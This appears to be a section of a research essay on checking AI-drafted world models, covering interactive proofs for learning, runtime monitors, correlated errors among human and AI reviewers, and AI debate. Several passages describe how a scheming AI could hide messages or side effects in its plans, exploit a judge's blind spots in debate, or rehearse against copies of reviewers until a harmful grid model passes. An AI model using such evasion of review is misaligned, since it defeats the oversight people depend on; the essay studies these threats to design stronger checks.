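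*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) formalizes how a buyer, the verifier, can check a model offered by a seller, the prover. The prover offers a rule for predicting labels and claims that its error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in a given class. The verifier can exchange messages with the prover and draw some labelled samples. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier with high probability, while a dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, should have only a small chance of getting a rule accepted if its error rate exceeds that bound.

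By a standard bound, a verifier needs only 738 random samples to estimate the offered rule's error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the rule is. If some rule in the class is known to be perfect, a low measured error is enough to show that the offered rule is close to the best. Otherwise the verifier also has to know how well the best rule does, and finding that out may require as much data as learning the rule.

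The prover can help by supplying a certificate that every rule in the class makes many errors. Suppose the rules predict that a power line will overheat whenever the air temperature reaches some threshold. The prover points to two groups of cases:

- In 10% of all cases, the line overheated although the temperature was below 30 degrees.
- In another 10%, the line stayed cool although the temperature was above 35 degrees.

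A threshold of 30 degrees or more gets every case in the first group wrong, and a lower one gets every case in the second group wrong. Any threshold therefore has an error rate of at least 10%. If the offered rule is wrong in 12% of cases, its error rate is at most two percentage points above the best threshold's. The verifier can check all three percentages on its own random samples, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on how the prover found the rule.

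Now suppose there are d types of line, each with its own threshold. Learning the thresholds takes a number of samples proportional to d. With a certificate for each type, the verifier needs only about √d samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 types, that is about 100 samples instead of 10,000. The saving comes from a statistical test of whether a distribution over d categories matches a stated one. Categories start to repeat after relatively few samples, much as 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. The test can detect a false list of frequencies because it changes how often those repeats occur.

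This protocol gives a slightly weaker guarantee, since the accepted rule may have up to twice the best possible error plus ε. The weaker guarantee does not explain why the protocol needs fewer samples, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without a prover, learning a rule even to this standard takes roughly d samples, as does estimating the best rule's error.

They also give a protocol for a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. The prover can find out the label of any input it chooses, as a laboratory can set up an experiment, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier asks the prover for labels, including some it already knows from its own examples. The prover can't tell which ones those are, so it risks being caught whenever it lies. The protocol assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

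Verifying a claim about a rule can take as many samples as learning the rule, up to a logarithmic factor. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with a class in which each rule outputs "no" on exactly half of the possible inputs, when the correct output is always "yes". The best rule is the one whose "no" inputs come up least often. To check a claim about it, the verifier has to learn a lot about which inputs are rare, and no message from the prover can replace the samples this takes. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds further protocols that make checking easier than learning for other classes, so whether checking is easier depends on the class.

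Cryptographers can already prove that a company ran a given training program correctly on given data. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this would not protect the buyer, because the data may be skewed or the training may have gone badly even though every step was correct. Their own protocols test the company's model against samples from the world, regardless of how the company obtained it.

### Proofs about a distribution

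Chiesa and Gur began the study of similar proofs about distributions in 2018, and Herman and Rothblum developed it further. Suppose someone claims to know how many of N conceivable kinds of fault on a grid actually occur, or how evenly they occur. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), estimating such quantities from samples alone takes about N samples, apart from logarithmic factors, while about √N are enough with help from an untrusted prover. For a million kinds of fault, that means roughly a thousand samples instead of a million.

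That protocol requires the verifier to keep its random choices secret, since a prover that knew them could prepare its answers. A later protocol by Herman lets the verifier make its random choices public but needs about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 for a million kinds of fault. The 2026 paper adds a form of privacy that protects individual records in the data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to evaluating trained models, and *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) extends it to certificates that outsiders can also check.

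All these results assume that no one has manipulated the verifier's samples and that the samples come from the same fixed distribution as the cases that matter later. The theorems do not apply if the prover can influence which faults get into the verifier's records, if the grid changes after the check, or if an AI searches for unusual situations in which the rule fails.

Proofs about distributions also tolerate small errors by design, because they only distinguish a distribution that has the claimed property from one that is far from having it. If "far" means a difference of more than 1%, a verifier may accept a list of fault types that omits 1% of all faults, and those could include the ones that cause blackouts. A smaller tolerance requires many more samples. The standard bound for measuring an error rate to within ε grows with 1/ε², so an accuracy of one in a million would take on the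 order of a trillion samples.

A rule can also be inaccurate even when it is close to the best in its class. The overheating rule was within two percentage points of the best threshold, yet it was wrong in 12% of cases. If overheating also depends on wind, no temperature threshold will predict it well. The certificate may show that every rule in the class makes many errors, which is a good reason to ask for a richer class, but the protocol can't identify wind as the missing variable.

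### How these checks compare with a kernel

| | Proof checker | Runtime monitor | Interactive proof about data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a few thousand lines, shared by all proofs in a logic | A formula, sometimes very short, for each model | A set of messages and a statistical test for each class of rules |
| Evidence | The proof file | Sensor readings | The prover's messages and the verifier's own samples |
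| Who can repeat the check | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the recorded readings, after the event | Anyone who can draw new samples |
| What acceptance means | The statement follows from the axioms | The system has behaved as the model allows so far | The claim is probably true to within a stated tolerance |

The monitor's formula can be far shorter than a proof checker's kernel, but the trusted base also includes the sensors, the clock, the backup controller and the computer that runs them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a system only if the decision module and the safety controller run correctly in every cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection, whereas a crash in a proof checker's kernel only leaves a proof unchecked.

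Independence is also harder to achieve with monitors than with kernels. Two monitors that use the same camera will both miss an obstacle that the camera doesn't show. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a component don't protect against design faults, which are common in machine learning, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Even then, two monitors derived from the same model share its omissions.

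Interactive proofs come closer to a kernel in one respect, because their guarantees hold against any prover, however dishonest or capable. They allow a small chance of accepting a false claim, but a verifier can reduce it by repeating the whole exchange. If a false claim passes 5% of the time, it will pass three independent repetitions about 0.01% of the time. Each repetition needs fresh samples, and repeating the exchange doesn't reduce the tolerance ε. A second buyer who doesn't trust the first also has to draw new samples.

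A correct proof stays correct, but a monitor's acceptance covers only the run so far, plus the time until the next check if there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. If engineers discover that a car's model overestimates its brakes on wet roads, they can correct the model and derive a new monitor from it, but the new monitor will help only on later journeys.

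## Can independent reviewers or other AI systems take the checker's place?

Runtime monitors and interactive proofs can test a world model's predictions about measured quantities. People still have to judge whether the model leaves out a danger and whether the specification requires the right thing. Engineers usually settle such questions by having several reviewers read the text and accepting it if none of them finds a serious flaw. AI systems can now review texts too, far more cheaply than people can.

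### Models that people can read

Ammann's case for guaranteed safe AI depends on independent reviews. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, but that in guaranteed safe AI they are written down where different people can inspect them. Ammann contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it is unclear how they affect what the model does.

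She wants narrow AI systems, trained to be fluent in the modelling language, to help human experts write the models. They would draft parts of a model on request and suggest edits. They would also search for counterexamples, which are consequences of the current draft that they predict will surprise the expert. For the power grid, a counterexample might be a plan that meets every requirement but leaves the hospital without power.

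Ammann opposes fully automating the modelling because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes and, if the AI were scheming against them, to its aims. She says the models should "ideally remain fully human auditable".

Ammann proposes a stricter safeguard for the AI's solutions, such as a plan for running the grid. An AI that can choose among many acceptable plans could use the choice to hide a message or a harmful side effect, so she would require a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only supply that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This safeguard doesn't carry over to world models, because a grid has many acceptable models. Whoever drafts one makes thousands of choices about what to include, so someone has to read the result.

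### How much can a person audit?

Researchers at Texas A&M University have published an artificial but realistic model of a power grid covering the eastern United States. It has 70,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A reviewer who spent one minute on each bus would need 1,167 hours, or about 29 working weeks.

Formal text takes time to read as well. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which draws on a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, advises programmers to read no more than about 400 lines at a sitting and no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, a model of 100,000 lines would take 333 hours to read. An AI could rewrite the model overnight, and the reviewers would then have to work out which of their conclusions still held. Much shorter texts can also go without a careful check, as parts of the 5,600 lines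 of definitions behind Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups apparently did.

A well-organised model needs less reading than its length suggests. The rule for how a transformer heats up can appear once, with a table listing the numbers for each transformer. An expert can study the rule and check a random sample of the table's entries. If 1% of 70,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry. If only one entry is wrong, the chance falls to 0.4%. Sampling is therefore likely to detect careless errors, which tend to be numerous, but unlikely to catch an author who needs only one false entry to get a plan approved.

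### Two reviewers

Suppose a model contains 100 flaws and each of two reviewers misses 10 of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of the 10 flaws the first missed, so one flaw remains. If the second misses 60% of those 10 flaws, six remain.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that both reviewers find | 81 | 86 |
| Flaws that only one finds | 18 | 8 |
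| Flaws that neither finds | 1 | 6 |

Nobody can see the last row when the review ends. The two reviewers with shared blind spots report 94 flaws between them and agree on 86, or 91%. The two independent reviewers report 99 and agree on 82%. The reviewers with shared blind spots therefore look more consistent, even though they missed six times as many flaws.

A standard method for estimating how many flaws remain fails in the same way. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Applied to two reviewers, the method multiplies the numbers of flaws each found and divides by the number both found. For the independent pair this gives 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 flaws, which is correct. For the other pair it gives 90 × 90 / 86, or about 94, which suggests that they have found every flaw, since they found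 94 between them.

More reviewers don't necessarily help. If 5% of the flaws are invisible to everyone with a certain training, ten such reviewers will still miss that 5%.

Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to notice than others. Suppose half the flaws are obvious and everyone finds them, while each reviewer misses 20% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that two reviewers will both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of all flaws. In fact, they will both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of all flaws.

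Reviewers with different strengths can miss fewer flaws together than they would if their misses were independent. If an electrical engineer misses only software flaws and a programmer misses only electrical ones, each may miss 10% of the flaws while together they miss none. Littlewood and Miller made this point about programs in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite that work, have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but say it is difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case and to estimate by how much.

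### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some safety-critical systems run several programs, written by separate teams from one specification, and take a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases.

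Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Several programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses accuracy when the angles are very small. Others made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs.

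Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers can't calculate the reliability of the whole system by multiplying the failure rates of its versions. They did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Their programmers were students working on one problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. But the versions shared failures because some cases are difficult for almost everyone, and that is just as true for people who read a grid model.

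### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using AI models from several companies as reviewers may not make their errors independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected from random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42% against 13%.

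Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models that both give the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. That could partly explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. The 60% figure describes how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the two-reviewer calculation needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is.

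In an experiment closer to reviewing, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. Its scores were especially inflated for models from its own company. An AI reviewer that would have left solar storms out of the grid model will likewise accept a model from another AI that leaves them out.

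More recently, *TIGER* (2026) studied judgements that have no answer key. Two human researchers and three AI models (OpenAI's Terra, Google's Gemini 3.7 and Anthropic's Haiku) rated research ideas. The experimenters trained a separate program to predict each rater's preferences, then tested each program on the other raters. The program trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's preferences 91% of the time, almost as well as the program trained on Gemini's own ratings. It predicted the two people's preferences only 54% and 46% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The program trained on each person's ratings predicted the other person's preferences about 75% of the time.

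Two people are a small sample, and all the predicting programs started from the same AI model, which may learn AI preferences more easily than human ones. Even so, a developer who asked these three models to choose between research ideas would have received nearly the same answers from all three.

Copies of a single model offer even less variety. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive experiments, either alone or as a team of copies. On average, the teams' proposals were not measurably better than those of agents working alone.

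### How well AI models judge safety research

Reviewers also have to be good at the job, and AI models have done poorly on one relevant test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scorers per proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

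The researchers' first opinions were close to useless as a standard. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched those of others 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, the overall figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement against the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, because comparing the partners with each other would have counted persuasion as agreement.

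For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had rated the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and every other model was statistically indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

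In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test with 502 questions, controls for the same effect by asking each question in both orders and giving credit only if the model is right both times. The models in *TASTE* also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

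Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These results don't show that AI models are bad at finding flaws. *TASTE* measures whether models agree with people about which proposal is more valuable, and the people may be wrong. A reader of the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Whether a grid model omits a type of fault is a more definite question, and AI systems were very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel.

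AI systems also do well at research when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions and tried again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting AI agents search for fixes to known alignment failures: each fix can be tested against an objective benchmark, whereas on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement can let errors pass.

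An AI reviewer is therefore likely to be most useful when it states its doubts as claims that others can test. Instead of saying that a model looks incomplete, for example, it could say that the model rules out a fault recorded on 3 March, and a clerk could then check the records.

### Debate between AI systems

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is a method for extracting such checkable claims. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question that is too large for the judge to check directly, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. Each can point out the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge only has to examine the step they end up disputing.

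Suppose an AI says that the 1,024 districts in a grid model have 8,200 megawatts of emergency supply in total. The judge can't visit them all. A second AI disputes the total, so the first has to split it into a figure for each half of the districts. If the total is false, at least one of these figures must be false too, and the second AI picks that half. The first AI then splits that half's figure in the same way, and the process repeats. After ten rounds only one district is left, and the judge goes there to measure its supply. If the first AI lied about the total, an opponent that knows the true figures can always force it into a false claim about that last district. An honest AI can defend the correct figure in every round.

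Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe the gain in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in NP, the class of problems with short certificates, such as whether a formula is satisfiable. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, and it includes working out who wins in many two-player games.

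The theorem assumes that the judge is always right about the final small question. In the example, if one district's meter reads too high, a dishonest AI can put all the missing megawatts in that district, and the judge will confirm its figure. A judge who is right about 99% of small questions can therefore decide every debate wrongly if the AI knows which 1% the judge gets wrong. Averaging over many judgements doesn't help, because the debaters choose which question the judge gets.

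The honest AI also has to find the false step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a wrong conclusion and an error that neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where one AI breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how probable each is. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

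Experiments with real judges have produced moderate gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers argue opposite sides or a single adviser argue one. Debate improved accuracy by about ten percentage points overall. It helped people who started with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

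Debate did less well when the AI systems were much stronger than their overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher. A chess player with that advantage is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. The overseer's estimated success rate was 52% in debate and 10% in a game where it had to find a back door hidden in code, a task closer to auditing a world model.

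Debate can help catch omissions, which a proof checker can't detect. If one debater notices that the grid model leaves out solar storms, it can point this out, and the judge can look up whether such storms have damaged transformers before. But if both debaters are copies of an AI system that overlooks solar storms, neither will raise them. Debate also can't reduce a disagreement about values to a measurement. If the two sides disagree about whether it is acceptable to cut power to 40,000 homes to avoid a 5% risk of a regional blackout, the final question the judge has to answer is still what people want.

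### An author who can practise on the reviewers

All the percentages above depend on where the flaws come from. Suppose two reviewers are independent and together miss only 1% of the flaws that engineers make by accident. An AI seeking approval for a harmful plan could write 1,000 versions of the grid model, each hiding the danger in a different way, and try them on its own copies of the reviewers. At that rate, about ten would pass, and the AI could submit any of them.

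Unlike a reviewer, a sound kernel rejects every false proof, no matter how many an author submits. If a kernel has a bug, checking the proof with several kernels makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, and developers can fix the bug for good once someone finds it. No comparable fix exists for a reviewer's blind spot, because there is no written rule for what the reviewer should have noticed.

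Agreement among reviewers is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often they accept flawed models. Suppose half of all submitted models have a serious flaw and reviewers always accept the good ones. If they also accept 1% of the flawed ones, about 1% of accepted models are flawed. If they accept 6%, 5.7% of accepted models are flawed. If the people submitting models have practised until their flawed ones always pass, half of accepted models are flawed, the same share as before review, so approval gives the public no evidence that a model is good.

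A developer can make it harder for the author to practice against the reviewers by keeping their identities secret, using AI reviewers that the author can't access, and including people who test the world model against equipment and records instead of only reading it. The developer can also plant known flaws in a world model and count how many each reviewer misses and how many they all miss. These counts help measure how independent the reviewers are, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.
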